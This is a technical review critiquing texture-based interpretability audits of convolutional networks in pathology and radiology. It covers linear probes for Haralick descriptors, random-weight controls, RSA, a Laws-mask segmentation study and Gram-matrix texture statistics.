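where μ̂ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of the sensitivities. Br is large when the probe fits well and the patches agree with each other. The researchers then divide all the scores by the largest absolute value among them, which puts them between −1 and 1.

### The scores for contrast and correlation

Before fitting any probe, Graziani and colleagues correlated the six measurements with the network's output. Contrast had the highest correlation, 0.41, which corresponds to about 17% of the variance. In the sensitivity analysis, contrast had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25, so higher contrast pushed most patches towards "tumour". Haralick's correlation had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1, so higher values pushed towards "non-tumour". The probes for eccentricity and the Euler number were unstable and their Br scores were near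 zero, which is mildly reassuring because it means the method does not rate every measurement as influential.

Correlation's score of −1 means only that it scored strongest of the six concepts. The scaling always gives the strongest concept a score of 1 or −1, however weak its effect. Adding a seventh, stronger concept would shrink all the other scores.

The opposite signs of contrast and correlation may also be a single finding. Variance and correlation together determine contrast, so among nuclei with similar variance, a network that responds to higher contrast must respond to lower correlation. Graziani and colleagues connect their result to hyperchromatism, the dark staining of abnormal nuclei, but they report no probe for variance or mean darkness that could separate these possibilities.

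A more basic difficulty is that regression picks the direction v that best *predicts* contrast, which can differ from the direction in which the activations *move* when contrast changes. Suppose a layer has two units, the first responding to contrast plus brightness and the second to brightness alone. The best probe for contrast subtracts the second from the first, so v = (1, −1). If the output is the first unit plus twice the second, it equals contrast plus three times brightness, so raising an image's contrast raises the output. But the sensitivity is (1 × 1) + (2 × −1) = −1, and the auditor would report that contrast counts against a tumour. The 0.41 correlation and the positive score for contrast agree in sign, which makes such a reversal less likely here, but only an experiment that changes the nuclei's texture in the image could rule it out.

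The choice of layer also affects TCAV and Br scores. In the layer just before a logistic output, the gradient has the same direction for every patch and varies only in length. All sensitivities to a concept then have the same sign, so a single probe's TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. The ratio μ̂/σ̂ also has the same absolute value for every concept, so Br ranks the concepts by R² alone.

The researchers repeated the procedure 30 times and found that the scores for contrast, correlation, energy and area differed significantly from those of a random direction. This tests whether the scores are stable across refits, but not whether the result would hold for another network or another hospital's slides. Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020) obtained similar values in a longer follow-up, *Concept attribution*: 0.72 and 0.27 for contrast, 0.01 and −1 for correlation, and 0.05 and −0.53 for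 energy.

According to the follow-up, the researchers fine-tuned only the network's decision layer on tissue. If so, the hidden layers kept the weights they had learned from photographs of dogs and furniture, and learning to detect tumours cannot explain a probe's success in those layers. The 2018 paper had described the concepts as "learned in the early layers of the network".

### Random weights do almost as well

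A year after the group's first paper, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Muller (2019) ran a control in *Visualizing and Interpreting Feature Reuse of Pretrained CNNs for Histopathology*, comparing three copies of InceptionV3, another convolutional network. One had random weights, one had ImageNet weights, and one was trained further from ImageNet weights on 24,775 tumour and non-tumour patches, reaching 87% accuracy. They averaged each feature map over its area and fitted probes for energy, correlation and contrast at six depths, using 1,000 images and ten splits of the data.

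The R² of the random network was "just below" that of the other two, though the paper plots the values without tabulating them. Pretraining and fine-tuning raised R² somewhat and made it vary less between splits, and Graziani and colleagues concluded that the architecture acts as a prior on the features. In their abstract, they cite accurate probes as evidence that texture is discriminative after fine-tuning, but a score that random weights nearly match is weak evidence about what fine-tuning did.

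The control doesn't apply exactly to the 2018 result. These images had no nuclear outlines, so the researchers computed the descriptors over the entire patch. Averaging a feature map over the patch gives the probe the same kind of statistic, whereas measuring texture inside nuclei also requires knowing where the nuclei are. A network with random weights might be worse at locating them, but the researchers report neither a test of this nor Br scores for a random network.

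The tissue images may also be unusually easy. *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (2021) tested the features of several networks on Camelyon, the collection from which the lymph node patches come. A random convolutional network scored 0.74, and networks trained on natural images scored 0.80 to 0.82. The gap between random and trained networks was far wider on a set of satellite scenes with many classes, at 0.38 against roughly 0.72. On Camelyon, the mean colours of a patch alone scored 0.70, so simple image statistics are enough to detect tumours there fairly well.

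A second control from the same year seems to point the other way. Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019), in *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, trained InceptionV3 on 5,640 photographs of textures in 47 categories, once with the correct labels and once with labels assigned entirely at random. They probed an early layer and measured the mean squared error on 376 images held out from the fitting:

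| Network | Error for energy | Error for correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 2,000,000 | 800,000 |
| Trained on random labels | 0.017 | 0.10 |
| Trained on correct labels | 0.030 | 0.08 |

The error of 800,000 in the first row shows that the regression failed. Haralick's correlation lies between −1 and 1, so a probe that always predicted 0 would have an error of at most 1. The regression probably failed because many channels of the random network were nearly identical. An unpenalised regression can give such channels enormous weights of opposite sign that cancel on the images used for fitting but not on others. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, would probably have prevented this. We can't tell from this row whether the random layer contained the information, although Graziani and colleagues read it as evidence that training makes simple concepts available to a linear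 probe.

The other two rows are more useful. Probes predicted texture statistics about as well from a network trained to memorise random labels as from one trained on the real labels, and predicted energy slightly better. Over the course of training, however, the R² values for contrast, correlation and homogeneity were markedly higher in the network trained on real labels, while energy showed no significant difference. So some of the texture information in a trained layer seems to come from fitting the images, whether or not the labels are correct.

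### Why an untrained layer carries contrast

The earlier example of a filter with weights −1 and 1 gives the core of the explanation. It extends to any offset d. Put −1 on one pixel and 1 on the pixel d away, and let q(x) be the binned grey level at position x. Averaged over the N positions where both pixels fit in the image, the squared output is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \big(q(x+d)-q(x)\big)^2 = \sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,p(i,j) = \text{contrast}.$$

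The two sums contain the same terms, but the first goes through the pairs in order of position and the second groups them by their grey levels.

Networks usually rectify (set negative values to zero) instead of squaring. Write r(z) for the rectified value of z. A filter and its negative together give r(z) + r(−z) = |z|, and the average of |z| is dissimilarity, another statistic of the co-occurrence matrix. Contrast takes a few more filters. For any whole number z of at least 0,

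$$z^2 = r(z) + 2r(z-1) + 2r(z-2) + \dots$$

For example, 3² = 3 + 2×2 + 2×1. With eight grey levels, differences never exceed 7, so seven copies of the filter with different thresholds cover the positive differences and seven more cover the negative ones. After average pooling, a linear probe with weights 1 and 2 gives Haralick's contrast exactly, even though the network has learned nothing.

Nobody has to choose the filter weights this carefully. Let R(d) be the average product of the grey levels of two pixels d apart. If a 3 by 3 filter has weights w, its mean squared output is, apart from effects at the image border,

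$$\sum_{s,t} w_s w_t\, R(t-s),$$

where s and t run over the nine cells of the filter. A 3 by 3 grid contains only 13 different separations, counting d and −d as one and including zero. Thirteen random filters therefore give thirteen equations in thirteen unknowns, and contrast is 2R(0) − 2R(d). A linear probe can recover it perfectly from the mean squared outputs of almost any thirteen filters. Real networks have colour channels, which add unknowns, and they rectify, which only approximates the square. They also have dozens of filters in the first layer and hundreds later on. Binning hardly matters when the bins are narrow and have the same width in every image, since it then mostly rescales the differences by a constant.

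The argument is weaker for the other descriptors. Correlation divides by the variance, and energy squares the frequencies *after* averaging over the image. A linear probe on pooled activations cannot perform either operation, so it can predict these descriptors only as far as they vary with the pooled averages. In the 2019 control, it evidently predicted them fairly well.

Texture synthesis can also work with untrained networks. *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) measured correlations between the feature maps of a single convolutional layer with random filters, then searched for new images with the same correlations. The results often looked as good as textures made with a trained 19-layer network. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) also produced textures from random weights, and concluded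 that if a visualisation works equally well on an untrained network, it explains the architecture and not the training. Untrained networks can score high in RSA for similar reasons.

The derivation also implies that averaging a filter's outputs before rectification leaves little more than the patch's mean colour. Along a row of pixels, the differences between neighbours add up to the last pixel minus the first, so the positive and negative outputs of a difference filter almost entirely cancel. This fits the 2020 paper, in which average pooling at the first convolutional layer gave an R² of 0.0 for contrast. Maximum pooling, which isn't linear, gave 0.24.

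However, not all the zeros in that paper have this explanation. The table shows the R² for energy at increasing depth, with the number of channels that each layer of a standard ResNet has:

| Layer | Channels | Average pooling | Maximum pooling | Pooling and ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 64 | 0.0 | 0.49 | not reported |
| res2a | 256 | 0.0 | 0.24 | not reported |
| res3a | 512 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
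| res4a | 1,024 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| res5a | 2,048 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Res2a comes after rectification and still gives an R² of 0.0 with average pooling. It has 256 channels, and the regression had 300 patches, some of them presumably held out. Ordinary least squares predicts new data worst when the number of variables is close to the number of examples, because the fit is then distorted to pass through every point. With many more variables than examples, the usual solution is the one with the smallest weights, and predictions improve again. This would produce about the same dip at 256 channels and rise afterwards even if every layer held the same information. Ridge regression removes most of the problem, and with it R² rises only from 0.64 to 0.71 between res3a and res5a. An auditor using the average-pooling results could therefore mistake the effect of channel counts for evidence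 of where the network learns texture.

### Probes compared with distance tables

Probes and RSA can disagree completely about the same layer. Take a layer with 100 independent units. One carries contrast and nothing else, with a variance of 0.01 across images. The other 99 carry unrelated properties, each with a variance of 1. A probe only has to read the one unit, so it reaches an R² of 1. The squared distances between images are sums over all 100 units, and for normally distributed activations their correlation with the squared distances in contrast is

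$$\frac{0.01}{\sqrt{99 + 0.01^2}} \approx 0.001.$$

An RSA audit would find no texture. Multiplying the contrast unit by 100 raises its variance to 100 and the RSA correlation to 0.995. The probe's R² is 1 before and after, because rescaling the unit doesn't change the information in the layer. RSA is sensitive to how much of the layer's variation a property accounts for, while a probe detects the property if any direction tracks it, even one with very little variance.

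Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) generalise this relation in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. Linear CKA is a close relative of RSA that compares tables of similarities instead of distances. They prove that it equals the average agreement between the best linear readouts of two systems, taken over all possible targets, when large readout weights are penalised. In the example above, reading a unit with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes a weight ten times larger than reading one of the others, so the penalty almost removes its contribution. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), another way to compare two sets of measurements, corresponds to the same average without the penalty, so directions with low variance count as much as those with high variance. A probe for contrast tests one target that the auditor picks, whereas CKA averages over all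 possible targets.

The disagreement occurs in current pathology foundation models, which are large networks trained without diagnostic labels on as many as 1.3 billion tissue patches. Each model turns a patch into a list of numbers called an embedding. Mishra and Lotter (2025), in *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis*, computed RDMs for six of these models on 50,000 patches from four kinds of cancer. To see what shaped the distances, they used Cliff's delta, which is 0 if patches from the same group are no closer together than other patches and 1 if every same-group pair is closer than every other pair. It ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 for patches from the same slide, but only from 0.12 to 0.21 for patches with the same disease from different slides.

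Disease has little effect on the distances, but *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology* reports that a linear classifier on the frozen embeddings of UNI, the predecessor of one of those six models, reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.99 on every task drawn from the same archive (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The comparison is loose because the classes and model versions differ, but the gap is too large for those differences to matter much.

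The slide effect could mislead any audit that uses Haralick descriptors. Slides differ in staining and scanning, which change both the embedding and the co-occurrence matrix. With 50 patches per slide, as in Mishra and Lotter's design, a texture RDM could match a model's RDM simply because both group patches by slide. Normalising the stain reduced the slide effect by only 5.5% to 20.5%. Comparing patches only within the same slide would be safer.

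Networks may also represent simple features more strongly and consistently than complex ones, which can bias the conclusions drawn from RSA and regression (Lampinen, 2025, *Representation biases*). *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) suggests that two models could therefore compute the same functions and still differ in their similarity structure. Contrast is close to the simplest thing a convolutional layer can compute, so RSA could easily overstate how much contrast contributes to what the network does.

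### Texture in pathology and radiology models since 2025

Most recent comparisons concern foundation models rather than the tumour classifiers of 2018 and 2019. Many of these studies compare how well two sets of features predict something, which doesn't show whether one set encodes the other. In *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?* (2026), 54 features based on counting cells came close to a foundation model at predicting gene activity in 284 breast cancer patients, with rank correlations of 0.518 and 0.561 respectively for immune genes. *Longitudinal Breast MRI for Early Treatment-Response Modeling* found practically no difference in area under the ROC curve between radiomics (hand-crafted measurements of scans, including Haralick's) at 0.670 and frozen embeddings at 0.672, though the uncertainty in that difference ran from −0.179 to 0.184.

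Fusion models, which receive both kinds of features as input, are no better suited to the question. *Radiomics–Foundation Fusion for Interpretable RCC Classification* (2026) shuffled one radiomic feature at a time in a kidney tumour classifier and found that co-occurrence and other texture features mattered most. This shows only that the combined classifier used the texture values it was given. *Interpretable Tissue Architecture Complements Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) tried all 511 combinations of nine groups of cell and tissue descriptors alongside the embeddings of two pathology models, and the changes in accuracy were less consistent than those in the area under the ROC curve. If adding a descriptor improves a prediction, the embedding probably didn't already contain it in an easily usable form, but a lack of improvement could mean either that the embedding already contained the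 descriptor or that the descriptor was irrelevant.

*Rad-VLSM* (2026) correlated individual deep features with radiomic ones. The highest correlations were around 0.52, for a measure of uneven grey levels, which is about 27% of the variance. A typical pair would be less correlated, because these are the highest values from many pairs of features already selected for being informative.

*Beyond the Encoder* (Pistos and Papież, 2026) makes a more careful comparison. Pistos and Papież adapted SAM2, a general model for outlining objects in images and video, to outline tumours in PET/CT scans. SAM2 summarises each outlined object in 256 numbers, which they related to groups of radiomic features for shape, intensity and texture using CCA. In 489 patients with three types of cancer, the summaries were clearly associated with shape and texture, although the model had only learned to draw outlines.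 After they also trained it to name the cancer type, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.781 to 0.851, while the association with radiomics generally weakened.

The better classifier matched the texture descriptors less, which casts some doubt on the idea that such a match measures what a classifier has learned for its task. In a second dataset, on whether head and neck cancer would return within two years, the match also weakened, but prediction got worse (from 0.631 to 0.584). The match therefore did not consistently rise or fall with performance. Because CCA ignores how strong a direction is, these results are closer to probing than to RSA, and an RDM comparison on the same tumours might give a different result.

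Fournier, Haefliger and colleagues (2026) ran the closest modern counterpart to the 2018 probes in *Prognostic RNA-splicing archetypes in breast cancer*. They used linear regression to predict 131 hand-crafted descriptors of colour, texture, shape and cell composition from the embeddings of six pathology foundation models, on 103,023 patches from one breast cancer dataset and 186,554 from another. Texture and colour were easier to predict than the shape of nuclei. Descriptors of the whole patch, or of the material between cells, were better represented than those of the nuclei.

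Fournier and colleagues interpret this as a bias of the models towards broad tissue context. The derivation above suggests a less interesting contribution from the architecture, since averages of local texture over a whole patch are easier to read out of a network than texture confined to nuclei. A network with random weights would help distinguish the two explanations, because it should show much the same ranking if architecture is responsible. Fournier and colleagues describe no such baseline. They also don't say whether patches from one patient could fall on both sides of a split in the five-fold cross-validation, which would matter because they found that the embeddings separate clearly by patient.

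## A 2026 texture audit of medical segmentation networks

In *Improving deep learning explainability by elucidating texture-based learning patterns*, Abdullah, Billah and colleagues (2026) filtered medical images and trained new networks on the filtered images, whereas linear probes test an existing network for texture. Their networks perform segmentation, labelling every pixel as inside or outside a lesion. They concluded that such networks "inherently rely on spatial texture information", but their results support a weaker claim, that the filtered images contain enough information to outline most lesions. The co-occurrence descriptor they single out, autocorrelation, mostly measures brightness.

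### Laws' texture masks

The filters go back to Kenneth Laws, who proposed around 1980 to measure texture with small grids of weights. Each grid, or mask, combines two lists of five numbers:

- level, L5 = (1, 4, 6, 4, 1)
- edge, E5 = (−1, −2, 0, 2, 1)
- spot, S5 = (−1, 0, 2, 0, −1)
- ripple, R5 = (1, −4, 6, −4, 1)

Multiplying every number in one list by every number in another gives a 5 by 5 mask. L5E5 has the level weights down its columns and the edge weights along its rows, so it blurs the image vertically and compares left with right. It therefore responds to vertical edges, and its transpose, E5L5, responds to horizontal edges.

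Combining the four lists in pairs gives sixteen masks. Course notes from the University of Washington describe the full procedure, in which the analyst sums the absolute filter output in a 15 by 15 window around each pixel, then averages each mask's result with that of its mirror image. Nine measurements remain after the analyst drops L5L5, which only blurs the image. Abdullah and colleagues used the same nine combinations to make nine filtered versions of every image, but they don't specify whether they also summed the output over windows.

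### Training 360 networks

The study used 904 mammograms, 10,015 close-up photographs of skin lesions and 1,000 endoscopy images of polyps in the gut. Abdullah and colleagues made a second copy of each set with CLAHE, a common method that boosts contrast separately in each part of an image. They also made nine filtered versions of each of the six resulting sets, which gave 60 versions including the unfiltered ones. They trained six segmentation architectures on each version, for a total of 360 networks.

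The audit scored the networks by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true lesion divided by the number in either. A perfect outline scores 1. The level-edge mask (L5E5 with its mirror image) ranked in the top three of the nine masks in 35 of 36 tests, and first in 32. The table lists the unfiltered score, then the level-edge score, both without contrast enhancement.

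| Network | Mammograms | Skin lesions | Polyps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3 | 0.8699 / 0.8258 | 0.8895 / 0.8892 | 0.8823 / 0.8421 |
| FCN | 0.8485 / 0.8178 | 0.8905 / 0.8855 | 0.8836 / 0.8427 |
| FPN | 0.8249 / 0.7714 | 0.9089 / 0.8887 | 0.8794 / 0.8209 |
| LinkNet | 0.8145 / 0.6218 | 0.9058 / 0.8798 | 0.8566 / 0.8242 |
| HRNet | 0.6456 / 0.6679 | 0.8408 / 0.8378 | 0.7759 / 0.6987 |
| U-Net | 0.6209 / 0.5637 | 0.8586 / 0.8229 | 0.7202 / 0.5825 |

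The filter barely lowers performance on skin lesions. Elsewhere the drop is usually 0.03 to 0.08, but it is 0.19 for LinkNet on mammograms and 0.14 for U-Net on polyps, so "comparable" overstates the performance of some of these pairs.

Small differences in the table mean little, because the study trained one network per combination. An earlier paper by the same group, *Explainability in Deep Learning Segmentation Models for Breast Cancer* (Billah, Manandhar and colleagues, 2024), gives some idea of the variation. In that paper, DeepLabv3 scored 0.8264 with the level-edge mask on the same mammogram collection, almost exactly the 2026 value, while U-Net scored 0.6038, 0.04 higher than in 2026.

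The scores should also be compared with a baseline. A program that labels every pixel as lesion has an IoU equal to the lesion's share of the image. That share can be large, since Billah and colleagues cropped the mammograms around the lesions. If lesions filled 40% of a typical crop, this program would do about as well as U-Net did with its best mask on the contrast-enhanced mammograms (0.4035). Abdullah and colleagues don't report this baseline, but most of their scores are too high for it to matter much.

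### A level-edge mask keeps the outline

Abdullah and colleagues treat success on the filtered images as evidence that texture matters. But the mask that did best also preserves shape.

If a lesion has no texture, it is a uniform patch, here h grey levels brighter than a uniform background. As the mask crosses a vertical border from dark to bright, the edge weights give h, 3h, 3h and h at four successive pixels, and zero everywhere else. The level weights add up to 16, so they multiply these values by 16. The mirror mask does the same at horizontal borders. The filtered image therefore shows only the lesion's outline, and a network can segment the lesion by filling in that outline.

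Real lesions often have gradual borders, which favour the level-edge mask even more. Suppose the brightness rises by g grey levels per pixel from left to right across the mask. The level-edge mask, L5E5, then gives 16 × 8g = 128g. The other eight combinations give zero on any constant slope, whatever its direction, because their positive and negative contributions cancel. They respond only where the slope changes, such as at the foot of a border or around a tight curve. We would therefore expect the level-edge mask to rank first if the networks responded to blurry outlines and ignored texture.

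The study left out the L5L5 mask, which could have helped to separate the two explanations. L5L5 blurs the image, which removes the finest texture but keeps brightness and most of the outline. If networks trained on L5L5 images had done as well as those trained on the originals, fine texture would not have been necessary. A stronger blur would extend the test to coarser texture.

### Sufficient is not the same as used

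Even if the filtered images had contained only texture, the result would not show what the original networks use. A network trained on filtered images can use only what the filter leaves. A network trained on the originals can also use brightness, colour and outline, so it may not rely on texture even if texture alone would have been enough.

Mütze (2024), in *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, explicitly distinguishes between how much a trained network relies on a cue, which most earlier work studied, and how much a network can learn from that cue. To study the second, Mütze trained separate networks on versions of street scenes and everyday photographs that contained only some of the cues. Neither texture nor shape clearly dominated, and shape and colour together, without texture, gave surprisingly strong results. If several different sets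 of cues are each sufficient, success with one set doesn't show which cues a network uses when it has all of them.

To find out what the original network uses, an auditor has to change the texture in an image and check whether that same network's output changes. Arora and Lee (2024) did this with a mammogram classifier in *Understanding impact of textural changes for mammogram analysis using counterfactuals*. They found that lesion shape was key to classifying images with lesions, while background texture was important for normal ones. Segmentation networks may behave differently, but this result is a reason not to assume that texture drives decisions about lesions.

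### Comparing feature maps by cosine similarity

For each architecture and image set, Abdullah and colleagues also compared the feature maps of the network trained on unfiltered images with those of each network trained on filtered ones. They used cosine similarity, which multiplies two lists of activations entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the Euclidean norms of both lists. It is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other. The level-edge network ranked among the three most similar in 34 of 36 cases and first in 20. The highest similarity in each case was between 0.28 and 0.70.

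They call this "strong behavioral alignment", but unrelated networks could produce similar numbers. Rectified activations are never negative, so their products cannot cancel. Suppose two maps are unrelated, and that before rectification their values follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. After rectification the mean is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and the mean square is 1/2. The expected similarity is then

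$$\frac{(1/\sqrt{2\pi})^2}{1/2} = \frac{1}{\pi} \approx 0.32.$$

U-Net's highest similarities ranged from 0.28 to 0.36, and DeepLabv3's from 0.29 to 0.41. The true chance level depends on the layers and on how the researchers combined them, so these networks may still share something. The paper does not report the similarity between two networks trained on the same unfiltered images from different random starts, which would be a useful reference.

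Unlike representational similarity analysis, cosine similarity also assumes that the two networks' channels match, which is unlikely unless they started from the same weights.

The architecture affected the similarities more than the filter did. HRNet's best similarity values all fall between 0.66 and 0.70. On mammograms, the three HRNet networks trained on filtered images that were most similar to the original network scored 0.6658, 0.6653 and 0.6646, and one of them was trained on ripple-ripple images. Ripple-ripple never ranked in the top three for segmentation, so a network evidently could have feature maps similar to the original's without segmenting well.

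According to the abstract, networks learn texture "primarily in the early layers". But the published similarities are averages over layers, so they cannot show where in the network the resemblance is greatest.

### How the descriptors were ranked

In the part of the study closest to a Haralick audit, Abdullah and colleagues computed twelve co-occurrence descriptors for both the input images and the feature maps of each network's last layers. They report autocorrelation as "the most significant texture feature" across all networks and image sets, but do not state how they measured significance.

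The 2024 paper does give a rule, which counts a descriptor as "significant" if it changed little between input and output. Billah and colleagues averaged the absolute difference between each descriptor's value in the raw images and its value in the final feature maps, then ranked the descriptors from smallest difference to largest. For DeepLabv3, the top three were an entropy-based measure called IMC1 (0.00075), autocorrelation (0.02375) and energy (0.07456).

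This rule favours descriptors that vary little. The *Image biomarker standardisation initiative* (2016), IBSI's reference manual, lists benchmark values for one CT scan processed in five ways. IMC1 stays between −0.239 and −0.175, while autocorrelation ranges from 369 to about 1,580. On raw values, IMC1 would nearly always rank above autocorrelation. A difference of 0.02 for autocorrelation suggests that Billah and colleagues rescaled the values first, but they describe no rescaling, and the choice of scale could change the ranking.

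IMC1 ranked first for all three networks in 2024, but the 2026 paper, a replication attempt, ranks autocorrelation first. Either the ranking rule or the result changed.

A descriptor that stays the same from input to feature map is also poor evidence that the network encodes it, because a layer that merely copied the image would preserve every descriptor. A feature map can encode a descriptor without preserving it. For example, a map that records the input's local contrast at every position is flat for an even texture, so its own contrast is zero even though it encodes the input's contrast perfectly. The probes for Haralick descriptors described earlier avoid this problem because they predict the input's texture from the activations.

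### Autocorrelation mostly measures brightness

Co-occurrence autocorrelation is the average product of two neighbouring grey levels, Σ i j p(i,j). This quantity already appeared in the derivation of contrast. With mean μ, variance σ² and Haralick's correlation ρ, it equals

$$\text{autocorrelation} = \mu^2 + \rho\sigma^2.$$

Only the second term depends on how the grey levels are arranged. For an image with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the first term is 10,000 and the second is at most 400. Raising the mean from 100 to 102 adds 404, slightly more than the 400 added by going from no correlation between neighbours to perfect correlation.

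IBSI's benchmark scan shows the same imbalance. In one configuration, the mean is about 21.35, the variance 18.6 and the correlation 0.84. The brightness term (the mean squared) is therefore 456, and the texture term (the variance times the correlation) is 16. Their sum matches the listed autocorrelation of 471 after rounding, and brightness accounts for 97% of it.

Abdullah and colleagues describe autocorrelation as the "linear dependency" of pixel intensities and say it captures repetitive patterns. "Linear dependency" fits Haralick's correlation, which they computed separately. A repeating pattern would produce peaks in the average product of paired intensities when the offset matches the pattern's spacing, so finding one requires values at many offsets rather than a single value.

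The misreading is common in medical imaging. *A deep look into radiomics* lists autocorrelation as a measure of the fineness and coarseness of texture. *Texture-based image feature analysis for the classification of oral squamous cell carcinoma* does the same and describes texture as unaffected by brightness. In its first set of images, autocorrelation ran from 36 to 62 for normal tissue and from 20 to 37 for tumours, but the tumour images may simply have been darker. If the texture term is small there too, the square roots of these values approximate the average grey levels, which would be about 6.0 to 7.9 for normal tissue and 4.5 to 6.1 for tumours.

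In a feature map, "brightness" means the average activation. Suppose the last layer of a segmentation network is near 1 inside the lesion and near 0 outside it. The product of two neighbouring activations is then close to 1 only when both lie inside the lesion, so autocorrelation roughly equals the fraction of the image the lesion covers. A network that had learned nothing about texture would produce the same value if it drew the same outline.

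The two main findings are also hard to reconcile. The level-edge mask removes overall brightness because its weights add up to zero, yet most networks still did well on the filtered images. This is some evidence that they can manage without overall brightness, which dominates autocorrelation.

### The case for clinical use

Doctors have good reason to want the kind of explanation Abdullah and colleagues propose. A heat map shows where a network responded, but not what pattern it responded to. A named texture could be compared with something radiologists already assess. For mammograms, Abdullah and colleagues suggest fibroglandular density, the amount of dense tissue in the breast, a known risk factor for cancer. Cancer researchers already measure co-occurrence texture across the whole breast, as in *Mammographic texture and risk of breast cancer by tumor type*, so a reliable link to those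 measurements would be useful.

The link to density still needs testing. A level-edge mask gives zero in any uniform region, dense or fatty, and responds to changes between regions. The filter's output could still track density if dense tissue is more uneven. Comparing that output with radiologists' density grades would show whether it does, but Abdullah and colleagues report no such comparison.

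The filtered networks may be more useful as replacements for the original networks than as explanations of them. Adding the same amount to every pixel leaves a level-edge image unchanged, except at the border, so a network trained on such images cannot respond to a uniform brightness shift between scanners. On skin lesions, DeepLabv3 trained on level-edge images had an IoU 0.0003 lower than the original network.

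## Texture statistics computed from the network itself, tested against human texture categories

A Gram matrix is a texture statistic computed from a network's own feature maps. *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) used Gram matrices to generate new textures. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether distances between Gram matrices group pictures the way people do. Gram matrices capture far more of a texture than Haralick's descriptors do, but an auditor can't use them as an independent check on the network that produced them.

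### From feature maps to new textures

Gatys and colleagues used VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Write F_ik for the activation of channel i at position k. A layer's Gram matrix has one entry for every pair of channels:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}.$$

An entry is large when two channels respond strongly in the same places. If one channel responds to vertical edges and another to red, their entry is high for a picture of vertical red stripes. Because each entry sums over all positions, the matrix records which features coincide but not where.

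To make a new texture, Gatys and colleagues computed the Gram matrices of a photograph in several layers, then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until its Gram matrices matched the photograph's. Matching only the first layer produced little more than structured noise. Matching all layers up to the fourth pooling layer produced images almost indistinguishable from the original texture, although the method sometimes failed on very regular patterns such as brick walls.

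The full description uses about 852,000 numbers per texture, most of which are unnecessary. The average activations of 1,024 channels, without any products of different channels, were enough to produce what Gatys and colleagues call "interesting textures". The linear probes in the tumour studies used the same kind of average.

The method failed when they gave VGG-19 random weights, and they concluded that learned filters are crucial. That conclusion is doubtful because *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* made good textures from one untrained layer. The paper multiplied the error by ten million to keep the optimiser from stopping too early, and it suggests that early stopping may have caused the 2015 failure.

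### Pairs of channels and pairs of grey levels

Gram and co-occurrence matrices are both second-order statistics, which summarise pairs of values. A co-occurrence matrix pairs the grey levels of two pixels a fixed offset apart, while a Gram matrix pairs the activations of two channels at the same position.

The arithmetic is the same, however. Suppose someone builds a layer by hand. Channel A_i is 1 wherever the pixel has grey level i and 0 elsewhere. Channel B_j is 1 wherever the pixel *one offset away* has grey level j. The Gram entry for the two channels is

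$$\sum_k A_i(k)\,B_j(k),$$

which counts the positions with level i here and level j one offset away. That is the co-occurrence count, taken in one direction. A co-occurrence matrix is therefore a block of the Gram matrix of a hand-made layer, and what distinguishes VGG-19's Gram matrices is that training chose the channels.

Trained channels in later layers cover large areas and respond to complicated patterns that no table of grey-level pairs at a single offset can describe. The two kinds of statistic are much closer in the first layer. For a grey image, a single filter's mean squared output and the average product of two filters' outputs, both taken before rectification, depend on the same averages as Haralick's contrast. An early layer's Gram matrix will therefore tend to agree with Haralick's descriptors even before training.

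Offsets longer than the filters are harder to capture, which may be why brick walls failed. *Incorporating long-range consistency in CNN-based texture generation* (2016) extends the Gram method to such long-range structure. One way to do this is to multiply one feature map by a shifted copy of another, which restores the offset used in Haralick's method.

### A yardstick made from the same activations

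An auditor might want to compare a layer's RDM with an RDM of the same layer's Gram matrices, and treat a high correlation as evidence that the layer encodes texture. An extreme case shows the problem. Suppose pooling has shrunk each feature map to a single position, so that one image produces a list of activations f and another produces g. Scale both lists to length 1, and let θ be the angle between them. Then

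$$\|f-g\|^2 = 2-2\cos\theta, \qquad \|G_f-G_g\|^2 = 2-2\cos^2\theta.$$

Rectified activations are never negative, so θ lies between 0 and 90 degrees, and both distances increase with θ over that range. The two RDMs therefore rank all image pairs identically, and their Spearman correlation is 1 for any weights and any images, even if the network is untrained.

Real convolutional layers have many positions, and the Gram matrix discards their arrangement, so the two RDMs match less closely. But both come from the same activations, so their correlation is partly a correlation of the layer with itself.

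Gram matrices also contain information about object category, not only texture in the everyday sense. Gatys and colleagues trained linear classifiers to name the object in ImageNet photographs from the Gram matrices of each layer. With the last pooling layer, the right label was among the top five guesses 87.7% of the time, against 88.6% for the complete network. The Gram matrix therefore kept nearly all the information about what was in the picture, even though it had lost the layout. If a late layer's RDM matches its Gram RDM, the shared structure could just as well be object category as texture.

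De Paolis and colleagues avoided this circularity by comparing the Gram matrices with labels that people had assigned.

### Forty-seven words for texture

The labels are English adjectives from the Describable Textures Dataset, which Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues presented in *Describing Textures in the Wild* (2013). They started with 98 words from earlier psychological research. They removed words about surface shape, such as "corrugated", and words with no clear visual meaning, such as "messy", then merged near-synonyms, which left 47 words, including "banded", "cobwebbed" and "zigzagged".

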